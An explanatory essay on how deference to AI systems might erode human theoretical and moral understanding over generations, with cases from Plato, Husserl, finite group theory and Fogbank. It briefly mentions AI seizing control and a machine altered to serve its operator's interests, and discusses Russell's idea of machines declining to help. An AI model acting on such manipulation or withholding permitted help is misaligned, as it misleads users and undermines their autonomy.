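# Deference to algorithmic systems and the loss of human theoretical and philosophical knowledge across generations

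## The claim and the argument behind it

A society inherits theories, arguments and methods from earlier generations, such as proofs in geometry, the case for keeping courts independent of governments, and ways of telling whether a medicine works. Its theoretical heritage consists of these and people's ability to explain, use, criticise and extend them. Algorithmic systems now do a growing share of that work. The term covers any software that produces a judgement, forecast or answer, from a program that scores loan applications to a chatbot that drafts an essay. Some writers fear that if people rely on such systems generation after generation, they will stop understanding the ideas and institutions they live by, and later stop caring about them.

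Understanding here means grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases. A pupil who understands that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees doesn't just know the fact, but can prove it and say why it fails for triangles on a globe. Deference means accepting a judgement because of who or what gave it, without weighing the reasons oneself. Everyone defers to doctors and timetables, usually with good results. The fear is that deference will become general and continue after the people who knew how to manage without it are gone.

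This claim differs from two better-known ones. The first is that AI will take control from people by force. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces that danger to machines that pursue fixed objectives which people specified badly. The second is that AI systems give false answers. Both concern systems that go wrong, but a theoretical heritage could decay even if the systems work well. Greater accuracy would fix the false answers but might worsen this loss, because it gives people more reason to defer. Even supposing, for the sake of argument, that researchers have overcome every technical obstacle to building capable and beneficial AI, Russell still considers it possible that humanity will grow feebler as machines take over the running of its civilisation.

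The claims overlap in one way, because people who no longer understand a field find it hard to notice when a system gives false answers in it or serves the wrong ends. The claim about lost knowledge also overlaps with gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence over their institutions in small steps, though that idea concerns power rather than knowledge.

### Forerunners

The best-known ancient version of the argument is in Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells a story about the invention of writing. The Egyptian inventor Theuth promises that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. King Thamus replies that it will do the reverse, because pupils who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories, and they will read a great deal without instruction and so appear wise while remaining ignorant. Socrates adds that a reader who questions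 a written text gets the same words back every time, and that the text needs its author to defend it. He thinks writing is useful only to remind someone who already knows the subject.

Thamus was probably right that readers would memorise less, but he did not foresee how much people would build on writings that no one could have memorised. His objection survives because Plato wrote it down. Sceptics can fairly cite the passage to show that people have feared such a loss before and gained more than they lost. It is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because someone reading a scroll still has to do the reasoning. A chatbot answers questions, which removes Socrates' complaint about silent texts, but it can also do the reasoning for the reader.

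Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a mock-scientific letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, shifted the concern from memory to dependence on machines. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever, and predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat them kindly, and people would probably be better off. Butler ended by demanding the destruction of every machine. He added that if readers thought this impossible, it proved that their servitude had begun and that they accepted it. The letter already describes people surrendering comfortably to machines, but they do not lose their knowledge. They stay on as the machines' physicians and know thoroughly how the machines work.

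In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people lose the knowledge needed to maintain the system they depend on. They live underground in separate cells, where a worldwide Machine feeds them, houses them and carries their conversations. They spend their days giving and hearing lectures. One celebrated lecturer warns against first-hand ideas and recommends learning about the French Revolution through a long chain of commentators, each reporting what the previous one thought. The engineers who understood the whole Machine have died. They left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion, but the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. People serve the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". When the music develops a fault and the bath water begins to stink, they complain, then get used to it. Eventually the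 apparatus that does the repairs needs repair itself, and nobody can fix it.

Forster's order of events matters for the argument because people lose the understanding while the Machine still works, and the breakdown only reveals the loss.

Isaac Asimov (1958), in *The Feeling of Power*, imagined a society in which a congressman has to check nine times seven on a pocket computer. Computers have long designed other computers, and the president doubts that anyone can know how one works. A low-grade technician named Aub has recovered multiplication on paper by imitating ancient machines he rebuilt as a hobby. He multiplies 17 by 23 correctly but cannot explain why he writes one digit under another, and he knows that seven times three is twenty-one because the computer always gives that answer. Aub has recovered a method without yet understanding it, by the definition above.

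Readers usually take the story as a warning, and it ends grimly, with the army wanting the rediscovered skill for manned missiles and Aub killing himself. But Asimov's plot also gives a reason to think such a loss need not be permanent. Aub, who is curious and has no practical motive, recovers the skill by studying surviving objects, and within months others extend it to division and perhaps square roots. If real curiosity works like Aub's, people might be able to recover lost knowledge as long as its products survive.

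### Russell on enfeeblement

Russell uses "enfeeblement" for the danger that people will lose capability and autonomy by depending on machines that serve them well. He explains his reasoning in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

Russell starts from stories of children who grew up in the wild without human company. Such children may learn to survive, but they do not speak, write poetry or try to find out more about physics. He concludes that thousands of years of culture produced scientific curiosity, which is not natural to human beings. People have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings, and he argues that they had to, because everything would otherwise fall apart. Societies came to reward learning with grades, public honours and Nobel prizes. Russell thinks these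 rewards exist mostly because they are functional, rather than because of Enlightenment ideas. Once machines can do the work, the rewards will no longer serve that function, and he suspects that the culture of learning might "decay very rapidly unless we take steps to avoid it". He ranks such a decay as a disaster alongside nuclear war and the destruction of the habitable biosphere.

The figure of a trillion person-years is an order-of-magnitude estimate, based on about ten years of learning for each of the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived. It conveys how much effort it takes to keep a heritage going, since every newborn starts from nothing and has to be taught, but not how quickly that effort would stop. The stories of wild children, if they can be trusted, show that curiosity depends on upbringing. They don't show whether the upbringing depends on practical need, and on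 that question Russell offers a hedged judgement. Schools kept teaching Latin for centuries after most of their pupils had stopped having any practical use for it, so a system of rewards can long outlive its original function, at least among an elite.

Russell also proposes a remedy, which is to build machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. He holds that in the long run people do not want to become feeble, so a well-designed machine would sometimes decline to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. In his 2022 essay, Russell is less confident that this would last. He writes that exertion is tiring and that short-sighted people may build systems that help a little more than they should.

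A point he makes elsewhere in the same essay raises a further difficulty: preferences change with experience, and people seem to absorb many of them from those around them. If a generation that grew up dependent no longer wants to exert itself, there is no reason for a machine that serves its preferences to stand back, so the remedy looks safest for people who still remember wanting to do things themselves.

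### The six premises

None of these writers states the whole argument. In full it needs six premises:

1. A theoretical heritage is living understanding, which records alone do not keep.
2. People defer to systems that perform better than they do or cost less.
3. People who defer lose skills they had, or never acquire them.
4. What one generation does not practise, the next does not receive in usable form.
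5. Neither private incentives nor curiosity corrects the loss.
6. The loss matters, because people can then no longer judge the systems that govern them, or because understanding is valuable in itself.

The first five premises are about what will happen, and they form a chain. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together only about a 33 per cent chance. But the premises can also be partly true. If curiosity keeps understanding alive in a small minority, the heritage survives among them while most people lose it. Whether that counts as the feared outcome depends on why the loss matters.

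The evidence for the premise that records are not enough comes from philosophical work on what understanding is and from historical cases in which documents survived but nobody could use them. Much of the case depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. It is uncertain how far this applies to theories, because proofs and arguments are meant to be written down. But judging which problems are worth working on, or which objections are serious, may be closer to a craft.

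Researchers can study deference directly by giving people advice from a program and recording when they take it. Sensible reliance differs from two failures, automation complacency and automation bias. People show automation complacency when they monitor an automated system too little because they assume it works. They show automation bias when they follow a system's advice, or do nothing because it gives no warning, instead of finding and weighing the evidence themselves. Even people who defer for good reasons can lose the skill, so showing that their deference was reasonable does not answer the argument.

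Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, because a system now does the work. An experimenter can test for this only by taking the system away and measuring what people can do without it. Non-acquisition is the failure to develop a skill because a system did the work during training. It is probably more serious for a claim about generations, because people who never had a skill cannot pass it on, whereas practitioners whose skill has faded at least know what competence looked like and may recover it with practice.

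Cultural transmission is the passing on of knowledge and skill through teaching, imitation and shared practice. Archaeologists and anthropologists can trace it over centuries, and psychologists simulate it in the laboratory with chains of participants who each learn from the one before. This research provides the only evidence about change across generations, which is the scale of the claim, and nearly all of it concerns societies without AI.

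The premise about incentives belongs largely to economics. A learning externality is the benefit to others from one person's learning, for which the learner is not compensated. Where it is large, people who consider only their own advantage will learn less than would be best for everyone. In a model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, this can lead to knowledge collapse, a long-run state in which shared general knowledge has vanished. The model shows what follows from its assumptions, but we have to observe real people to learn whether they behave that way. We also have to observe whether they stay curious, which is easiest in activities where machines already outplay the best humans and people remain free to give up.

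The last premise gives two reasons for concern: people who don't understand a subject themselves may fail to catch a system's mistakes, and understanding may be good in itself. Experiments can partly test the first, but the second needs philosophical argument because no experiment can settle it. A modest number of well-trained experts might be enough for oversight, but if understanding has value of its own, it also matters how many people have it.

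No study spans a generation of AI use, and none could yet. Chatbots built on large language models reached the general public in late 2022, and a child who started school that autumn is still in primary school as of October 2026. Pocket calculators and autopilots have a much longer record, but each took over a narrow task and left the rest of education and work to people. Any forecast over generations therefore has to combine short studies of AI with long studies of other things, and nobody has been able to check that inference.

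## What is lost when knowledge is recorded but no longer understood

The argument's first premise is that records alone can't keep a theoretical heritage alive. If they could, people could defer to machines for centuries and take the heritage up again whenever they liked. The Pythagorean theorem is a convenient example of what a record can and can't hold.

The Pythagorean theorem can be held as information or as know-how. The information is that a² + b² = c² in a right-angled triangle with short sides a and b and long side c, which a pupil can memorise and a database can store. The know-how is a procedure that builders can use all their lives without having heard of the theorem. To make a square corner, they mark three metres along one wall line and four along the other, then shift the second line until the marks are five metres apart.

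Understanding the theorem means being able to rebuild a proof of it. One proof starts with a square with sides of length a + b and places a copy of the triangle in each corner, so that the four long sides enclose a tilted square. The big square has area (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². The four triangles cover 2ab of it and the tilted square covers c², so its area is also 2ab + c². Subtracting 2ab from both totals leaves a² + b² = c². Someone who has followed this can also find the step it depends on, which nobody could learn from the sentence or the builders' procedure. The tilted figure has square corners only because the two smaller angles of the triangle add up to 90 degrees, and on a globe they don't. The theorem fails there for a triangle that runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back up to the pole, because all three of its sides are equal and all three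 of its angles are right angles.

Records can preserve theories as well as results, as when a book contains a theorem's proof. If nobody understands the proof any longer, the ability to follow it is lost by definition, because following a proof is something people do. People disagree about how hard it is for newcomers to regain that ability from the record once nobody is left to help them.

### Husserl on inherited geometry

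The philosopher Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, described in his 1936 manuscript *The Origin of Geometry* how people can inherit a science without its insights. Derrida reprints the manuscript in *Husserl's Origin of Geometry* alongside his own long commentary.

The account begins with an unknown first geometer who sees for himself that something must be so. The insight soon fades, but he can go through the reasoning again and recognise that he has reached the same result. When he explains it to companions, they follow the reasoning too, and the result is no longer private. There is only one Pythagorean theorem, however many people state it and in whatever language, whereas a tool such as a hammer exists in many copies.

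Writing lets a theorem outlast everyone who has thought it through. But readers can take in a written sentence without redoing the reasoning, much as people who skim a newspaper adopt the news as their own opinion. Husserl says the insight becomes sedimented in the inherited sentences. Readers can reverse this through deliberate work he calls reactivation. They make each element of a sentence's meaning explicit, then retrace the reasoning to the insights it rests on.

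Even better scholars could not avoid sedimentation entirely, because results in geometry build on earlier results. Husserl asks whether a geometer returning from a break must first retrace the whole chain to its beginning, and answers that this would make modern geometry impossible. Blomberg, in *Interpreting the concept of sedimentation in Husserl's Origin of Geometry*, notes that without a stable medium for passing on meaning, people would have to keep starting geometry over, but that Husserl also regards fixing meaning in language as harmful.

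Teachers therefore need to pass on both a science's sentences and the ability to recover the insights behind them. If they stop passing on that ability, students can still derive new sentences from old ones and engineers can still apply them, and this practical success hides the loss. Geometry would then be "a tradition empty of meaning", and Husserl believed that it already was. He blamed ordinary geometry lessons, in which pupils learn to handle ready-made concepts by strict method and get a drawn figure in place of the original insight.

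This resembles Forster's story, where people lose their understanding while the Machine still works. But Husserl's standard is much stricter than being able to explain a theorem and apply it to new cases. A mathematician who can prove everything in the textbook still falls short if she can't trace the basic concepts back to the everyday experience they arose from. The supposedly empty period was also productive, since Einstein had built his theory of gravity on curved geometry two decades earlier. Husserl allowed that a science could grow for centuries in this condition. So he explains well how a loss could stay hidden, but gives no reason to expect sedimentation alone to halt a science.

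### Mill on dead dogma, Stiegler on machines

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even a true opinion that people agree on becomes a "dead dogma, not a living truth" unless they discuss it often and without fear. His example was Christians who professed that the poor are blessed but did not live by that belief. He called such doctrines "dead beliefs" because they stay in the mind without reaching the imagination, the feelings or the understanding.

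Mill thought people need to hear a belief challenged to understand it. He exempted geometry because he thought all the argument in mathematics is on one side and students learn the demonstrations along with the theorems. His point applies better to inherited political ideas. Citizens who have never heard anyone attack the independence of the courts may know that courts should be independent without knowing what would go wrong if they weren't. Mill expected this problem to grow as knowledge advanced and more questions became settled, and he wanted teachers to devise a substitute for real opponents, modeled on Socrates' dialogues.

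In On Liberty, Mill argued that people lose their grasp of a belief's meaning when nobody disputes it, and he wanted teachers to provide a substitute for real opponents. A chatbot that argues the other side on request might be one. But Mill also insisted that people should hear objections from those who actually believe them, and a chatbot will defend whichever side the user picks. His evidence for the loss of meaning is his own impression of Victorian believers, whom he contrasts with the early Christians, so we can learn little from it about how quickly that loss happens.

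In *Automatic Society* (2015), the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler argued that digital automation takes theoretical knowledge from people as machines once took craft knowledge, so that the people who operate the systems no longer have the knowledge those systems embody. The comparison goes back to Karl Marx, whose argument the economist Michael Piore summarises in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*. A craft tool extends the person who uses it, but in mechanised production the person becomes an extension of the machine. Nobody could have mechanised a master pin maker's work directly, but once employers had split it into tasks such as pulling and cutting the wire, engineers could build a machine for each one.

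Piore's own factory observations complicate the comparison. He found that the engineers who designed a new machine, or the vendors who sold it, usually ran it first and then handed it over to workers with less schooling. Measured by formal education, the job had become less skilled. But the workers came to understand the machine differently from the engineers, often altered it, and had great trouble explaining what they knew. Mechanisation had produced new tacit knowledge as well as displacing old. People who work with AI may likewise develop a feel for when its reasoning is sound. That would be a skill, but they could have it without understanding the theory the system is reasoning about.

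### The classification of the finite simple groups

In one case from modern mathematics, nothing was secret and most of the record was in print. A group is the mathematical description of a set of symmetries, such as the rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which can't be broken down further, much as whole numbers factor into primes. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of three kinds of infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions.

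The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups covers more than 10,000 pages, in 500 papers by more than 100 mathematicians, according to the Abel Prize (2008). Daniel Gorenstein, who led the project, dated its completion to February 1981. This was premature, because Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the last major case only in 2004. That year Aschbacher also reviewed the theorem and "current progress on understanding it" in *The Status of the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2004).

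Soon after the 1981 announcement, Gorenstein and Richard Lyons decided to rewrite the proof. Solomon (2018), in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, explains that the existing proof was scattered over hundreds of journal articles, some of which cited articles that had never been published. Ronald Solomon joined them in 1982. Gorenstein died ten years later, and the first six volumes came out between 1994 and 2005. The seventh followed in 2018, when Solomon, by then an emeritus professor, hoped to finish all twelve by 2023. A year later Lyons and Solomon (2019), in *Update on GLS*, listed eight volumes as published and others in progress. The tenth appeared in 2023.

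Meanwhile, other mathematicians rely on the theorem as a premise, as Husserl said they must. Solomon praises Robert Guralnick for using it to solve problems in many fields. This reliance makes the rewriting harder, because reactivation here means working without forty years of results. For example, one statement that would help with a remaining case follows from a known theorem of Flores and Foote, but the rewriters cannot use that theorem because its proof depends on the classification, which is what they are trying to prove.

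It has also improved the proof, which people who only preserved the old papers would not have done. The original proof divided groups into "even" and "odd" types in a way that created many awkward cases, and the new version puts the boundary between the types elsewhere.

Solomon (2017), in *All About the CFSG*, quotes a referee who feared that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups would soon be one "that no one understands", if it wasn't already. Solomon replies that understanding a proof requires less than checking every line, and adds that he and Lyons were still finding small gaps. His distinction is sensible, since a mathematician can grasp the strategy and know why each case arises without having verified all of it. By that standard some people do understand the proof, including later recruits such as Inna Capdeboscq.

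So far, the case shows that even experts found the published proof hard to follow, and that a few of them took decades to make it easier. It doesn't show that people with no connection to the original work couldn't have done this from the papers alone, because people who worked on the original proof have always been there to help.

### Fogbank and the design of nuclear weapons

In the 1980s, the United States made Fogbank, a nuclear-weapon material whose composition is secret, for the W76, a warhead carried on submarine missiles. In 2000, it decided to make Fogbank again so that old warheads could stay in service. The congressional auditor GAO (2009) found that the agency responsible, the National Nuclear Security Administration, had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant survived from the old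 facilities.

NNSA knew this was a risk. It planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute material in case the attempt failed. It then opened the new plant about a year late and cut back the pilot work when other programmes needed the money. It also shelved the substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again after making it before. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, and the production problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant and its technicians ready.

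The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, drawing on an article by Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that NNSA staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records but made a purer material than their predecessors had. This was a fault because the warhead needed the old impurity. The earlier makers may have known this without writing it down, or they may never have known it. If they never knew, their routine worked for a reason that nobody understood, and archives or interviews with retired technicians would have been little help in recovering it.

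The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2009) reported NNSA's statement that it had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. People still disagree about what the episode proves. The Center holds that the auditors found bad management, not missing expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* adds that supporters of new warheads had used the loss as an argument, though recovery required only some emphasis on the problem. Both groups campaign on nuclear weapons, but the audit largely supports them on management, since GAO concluded that NNSA might have avoided the delay if it had followed its own plan. But NNSA needed the plan only because it had lost the knowledge and had to relearn it. Trained scientists with a large budget did so after a gap of less than two decades.

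Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the more general argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge as well as on equations and drawings. They drew on the history of nuclear programmes and the recollections of designers. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they argued, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the craft. The designers' testimony needs some caution, because people who say that documents could not replace their judgement have an interest in keeping their laboratories staffed. But the later case of Fogbank fits the prediction, since the knowledge did lapse and recovering it involved fresh discovery.

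After the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, weapons designers could no longer try out new designs as their teachers had. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) divides the history of the weapons laboratories into "charismatic", "routine" and "virtual" periods, and traces how teaching changed as the laboratories matured and lost their central experimental practice. He admits that the scheme is somewhat contrived, but it points to a kind of loss that better documents can't repair. Learners have the files and often the teachers, but can no longer carry out the practice themselves.

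This probably carries over only partly to theories. A complete proof contains everything a qualified reader needs to check it, whereas the record of a chemical process can omit a contaminant that the process depends on because nobody noticed it. Tacit knowledge in mathematics is more about seeing which parts of a proof matter and where an error is likely. Without that knowledge, a proof takes longer to recover and is harder to extend, but it can probably still be recovered.

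### Archives, recovered texts and extended minds

Fogbank's records were poor, and good records can be far more useful. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that teams at the now-closed Rocky Flats Plant built thousands of plutonium cores for nuclear weapons and documented every process in detail, and that those documents help the laboratory make better decisions today. AI models could make records more useful still, because they can explain a proof at whatever level a student needs and answer follow-up questions, even where no expert has ever lived. No earlier generation had such help. A student learning the classification of simple groups may soon be able to ask an AI model more questions than any of the mathematicians who proved it would have the patience to answer.

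To answer this objection, a defender of the premise has to show that the record omits something important, that learners can't tell a sound explanation from a plausible one, or that too few people will bother to learn. The first claim is convincing for Fogbank but weak for published proofs. As for the second, learners can get better at judging explanations with practice, but they have to want to practise. For theories, the defence of the premise therefore depends mainly on motivation, which the fifth premise addresses.

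Lost knowledge has also sometimes been recovered from texts alone. The last scribes who could write cuneiform died around two thousand years ago, and no teacher passed on their mathematics. In the 1920s and 1930s, Otto Neugebauer and others worked it out again from clay tablets. One tablet from about 1800 BC, called Plimpton 322, lists the short side and the diagonal of right-angled triangles whose sides are all whole numbers. The first row gives 119 and 169, so by the Pythagorean theorem the missing side is 120. Historians can read the numbers and work out the missing sides, but they still disagree about how the scribe found the numbers and what the table was for.

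Knowledge can be recovered after the tradition that carried it ends, but recovery draws on related knowledge that has survived. Neugebauer recognised the Babylonian methods because he already knew algebra, and the scientists who remade Fogbank had modern chemistry. Small societies have lost whole techniques, but people elsewhere still had knowledge that could help recover them. A loss would be irreversible only if understanding disappeared nearly everywhere, and in neighbouring subjects too, which did not happen with either Fogbank or cuneiform.

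Another objection is that even if people no longer carry the knowledge in their heads, this is not a loss. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and consults it as others consult their memory. They argued that Otto already believes a museum is at the address in his notebook before he looks it up. If so, what a reliable AI system holds might count as its user's knowledge, and a society with such systems would have lost nothing.

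Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept that people have always used artefacts to help them think, and that this has usually reorganised mental work rather than diminished it. But they argue that generative AI differs from earlier aids because it produces explanations, weighs evidence and recommends actions itself. They worry about delegation without structure, and recommend that systems give justifications, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources. Theirs is a position paper, and it does not measure how often the problem occurs or how often systems are designed to prevent it.

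The definition of understanding isn't enough to answer the extended-mind objection, because a person and an AI system working together may well explain the Pythagorean theorem and see that it fails on a globe. Answering the objection requires a reason why it matters which of them does the explaining, for instance that the person must be able to notice when the system is wrong, or that understanding is worth having for oneself.

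Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because he trusts it automatically. By that test, an AI system becomes part of its user's mind to the extent that the user stops questioning it, which is the deference that causes concern in the first place. Otto also wrote the entries himself and accepted each one at the time. A chatbot's user has usually neither written its answers nor accepted them beforehand, and the company that runs it can change them overnight.

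## When it is reasonable to defer, and what deference costs in philosophy

The argument's second premise is that people defer to systems that perform better than they do or cost less. They often have good reason to. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine checking any one of these beliefs, but not all of them. He also believed in relativity, but suspected he could never obtain the evidence for it because he had struggled with first-year calculus.

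Hardwig argued that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose Ann has studied the trials showing that a supposed cancer drug doesn't work, and Ben has good reason to think she did so competently. Ben may then reasonably believe her, even if he couldn't follow the trials himself. But his reasons are about Ann, and they don't strengthen the case against the drug. If Ben tells a friend, who tells another, the chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence.

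Even specialists depend on each other in this way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Their teams went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the community knows them. He thought people should not follow Kant's maxim of thinking for oneself on every subject, because they would end up with crude and untested beliefs. But he allowed a layman to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or dishonest.

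The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that civilisation advances as people increase the number of important things they can do without thinking. He was praising algebraic notation, and he compared deliberate thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only rarely and with fresh horses. Software that does the algebra saves still more thought. But Whitehead wanted people to save their thinking for decisive moments, so his argument doesn't support abandoning thought about a subject altogether.

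Linda Zagzebski went further than Hardwig in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working the matter out myself, the authority's belief should replace my own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Suppose a doctor gets 90 per cent of diagnoses right and a patient who reads up on his symptoms gets 60 per cent right. If the patient overrules the doctor whenever they disagree, he always ends up with his own diagnosis and is right only 60 per cent of the time. He can do better than the doctor only if he can pick out the cases where she is wrong, and his feeling sure is a poor guide to which cases those are.

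The same arithmetic applies if the doctor is a program, but the arithmetic measures only accuracy, not what the patient would have learned by working on the diagnosis himself.

### Moral testimony

Many philosophers find it odd to ask a friend whether eating meat is wrong and believe her answer without knowing her reasons, though few people find it odd to ask her whether animals can suffer and believe what she says. Philosophers call such an unexplained moral verdict pure moral testimony. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) gives an influential account of what it lacks.

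In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) accepts that there is moral knowledge and that a friend can pass it on, but holds that the friend can't usually pass on moral understanding by testimony. She explains this understanding as a set of six abilities. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, and she can do both for similar cases, such as wearing leather. People develop these abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim.

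On this account, understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases, and partly because it makes their actions morally worthy. An action is morally worthy when it is right and the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of self-interest. Hills imagines one who does so only because somebody told him it was right. He means well, but he isn't responding to whatever makes cheating wrong. He only has access to a moral compass, whereas a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", a phrase that *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* takes from Hills's 2009 article.

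Defenders of moral testimony have several replies. Karen Jones described Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising subtle cases of it. When women tell him that a man is sexist and he can't see why, he should believe them. Hills largely agrees, and holds that deferring is usually less than ideal but not always wrong. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that even if testimony gives people knowledge without understanding, ignoring it doesn't necessarily help them understand more. For example, a student who looks up the answer to a geometry problem can still find the proof.

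Julia Markovits argues that acting on moral testimony can have moral worth. A patient who takes a medicine on his doctor's word does the right thing for a good reason, and she thinks the same can hold in ethics. Hills objects that this view fails to distinguish the doctor, who responds to the evidence about the medicine, from the patient, who responds only to the doctor.

Paulina Sliwa suspects that the examples are misleading. An adult who has to ask whether killing innocent people is wrong troubles us because he doesn't already know, but he is right to ask. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) she also argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills neglects the role of first-hand experience in it. If Sliwa is right, occasional deference looks harmless, but the ability could still suffer if people handed over most of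 their moral decisions, because it depends on experience.

The replies make a good case that a person may sometimes defer on a moral question. They don't justify a whole society in always deferring, because Peter's deference makes sense only if the women he defers to can recognise sexism themselves.

People have less reason to defer in philosophy outside ethics, because a bare verdict is often of little use. A traveller who learns from a reliable source that it will rain tomorrow has what he needs. Someone who learns from an equally reliable source that free will is compatible with a world governed by physical laws still doesn't know how it could be, which is probably what he wanted to find out. Philosophers also disagree about most such questions, and Hardwig's own rule is that a layman who finds the best experts divided should suspend judgement if he can.

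### Losing the habit of judging

In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Kant worried about people who could judge for themselves but preferred not to. He defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance, and called it self-imposed when people lack courage rather than intelligence. He wrote that it is comfortable to have a book that understands for us, a pastor who has a conscience for us and a doctor who chooses our diet. In the doctor's case, Hardwig's argument for deference is stronger than Kant's objection, since patients who treat themselves often do it badly. The pastor example is closer to Hills's concern about moral deference.

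Kant also noticed that immaturity can become second nature. People whose guardians never let them try to use their own understanding can't do it at first, so it makes little sense to blame them for a lack of courage. Someone else would have to give them the practice.

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), Shannon Vallor describes how technology might take that practice away. Following Aristotle, she holds that moral judgement rests on skills people develop by repeatedly dealing with situations that call for them. A robot that cares for an elderly parent may do the job well, but it also takes away many of the family's chances to learn patience. Her term "moral deskilling" covers skills people never acquire as well as skills they lose. Vallor thinks technology might also improve moral skills, and she leaves open which will happen. Her argument is philosophical and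 includes no measurements of moral skill before and after a technology arrives.

### A reliable machine over three generations

Suppose a machine answers every ethical question correctly. Ruth has promised her brother to keep his gambling debts secret. His fiancée, who is about to buy a house with him, asks Ruth whether he owes anyone money. Ruth thinks her promise requires her to keep the secret. The machine's answer is that she should give her brother a week to confess, and tell the fiancée herself if he doesn't. Ruth compares this with her own reasons and sees that her promise can't oblige her to let someone else take on his debts unknowingly. There is nothing wrong with using the machine this way, because Ruth now understands promises better and would know what to do about a friend who was selling a car with a hidden fault.

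Her son Daniel grew up watching her argue with the machine and usually change her mind. When he has a similar problem, he takes its advice without arguing. His belief is rational by Hardwig's standard, because he has good reason to think the machine reliable, but by Hills's standard his action is right without having moral worth. It is debatable how serious that is for one man, since the person he might have deceived learns the truth either way. He could probably still work out the reasons if pressed, because he heard his mother give them.

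Daniel's daughter Leah has never heard anyone give reasons. She tells the truth when the machine advises it, and when her own child asks why, she can only say that the machine is always right. Even if every answer is correct, she has lost something practical as well as moral worth. Ruth mentioned the house purchase because she knew it mattered, but Leah might leave it out and get a correct answer to the wrong question. A good machine would ask her for more details, but she would first have to notice that she was facing a moral question. A machine could detect the question for her only if it watched most of what she did.

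Leah's grounds for trusting the machine are also weaker than they look. Suppose Ruth's generation carefully checked 1,000 of the machine's answers, chosen at random, and found no mistakes. If it had been wrong 0.3 per cent of the time, they would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of finding none (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), so they could be fairly confident that its error rate was lower than 0.3 per cent. Leah inherits their result, but it applies only to the machine they tested and the kinds of question they asked it.

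Suppose the company that runs the machine alters it to favour the company's interests in a few kinds of cases. Leah could compare its answers with old ones and find that they differ, but they might also differ because someone had corrected an error that Ruth's generation missed. She can't weigh the reasons for the answers, so she couldn't tell an improvement from a corruption. If she consulted a second machine and it disagreed, she would know that at least one of them was wrong, but not which. She would notice advice that led to obvious suffering around her, but probably not advice that caused a small injustice to people she never meets.

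Real systems do change in this way. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compared two versions of ChatGPT and found that advice on two famous dilemmas had moved towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. A user who deferred to both versions would have changed moral outlook without hearing an argument for the change. Comparing old answers with new ones is also difficult. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Newer models may be steadier, but Leah would have to rule out such effects before concluding that anyone had altered the machine.

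Leah is an extreme case. Children quarrel over toys and learn something about fairness long before they can consult a machine, and no society has got all its morality from one source. People would probably keep their grasp of lying and promising longest, because they get constant practice in daily life. They get much less practice with questions such as how harshly to punish a crime or what they owe to people not yet born. If a government let machines answer those questions, its political legitimacy would also be in question.

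### Can anyone follow the machine's reasoning?

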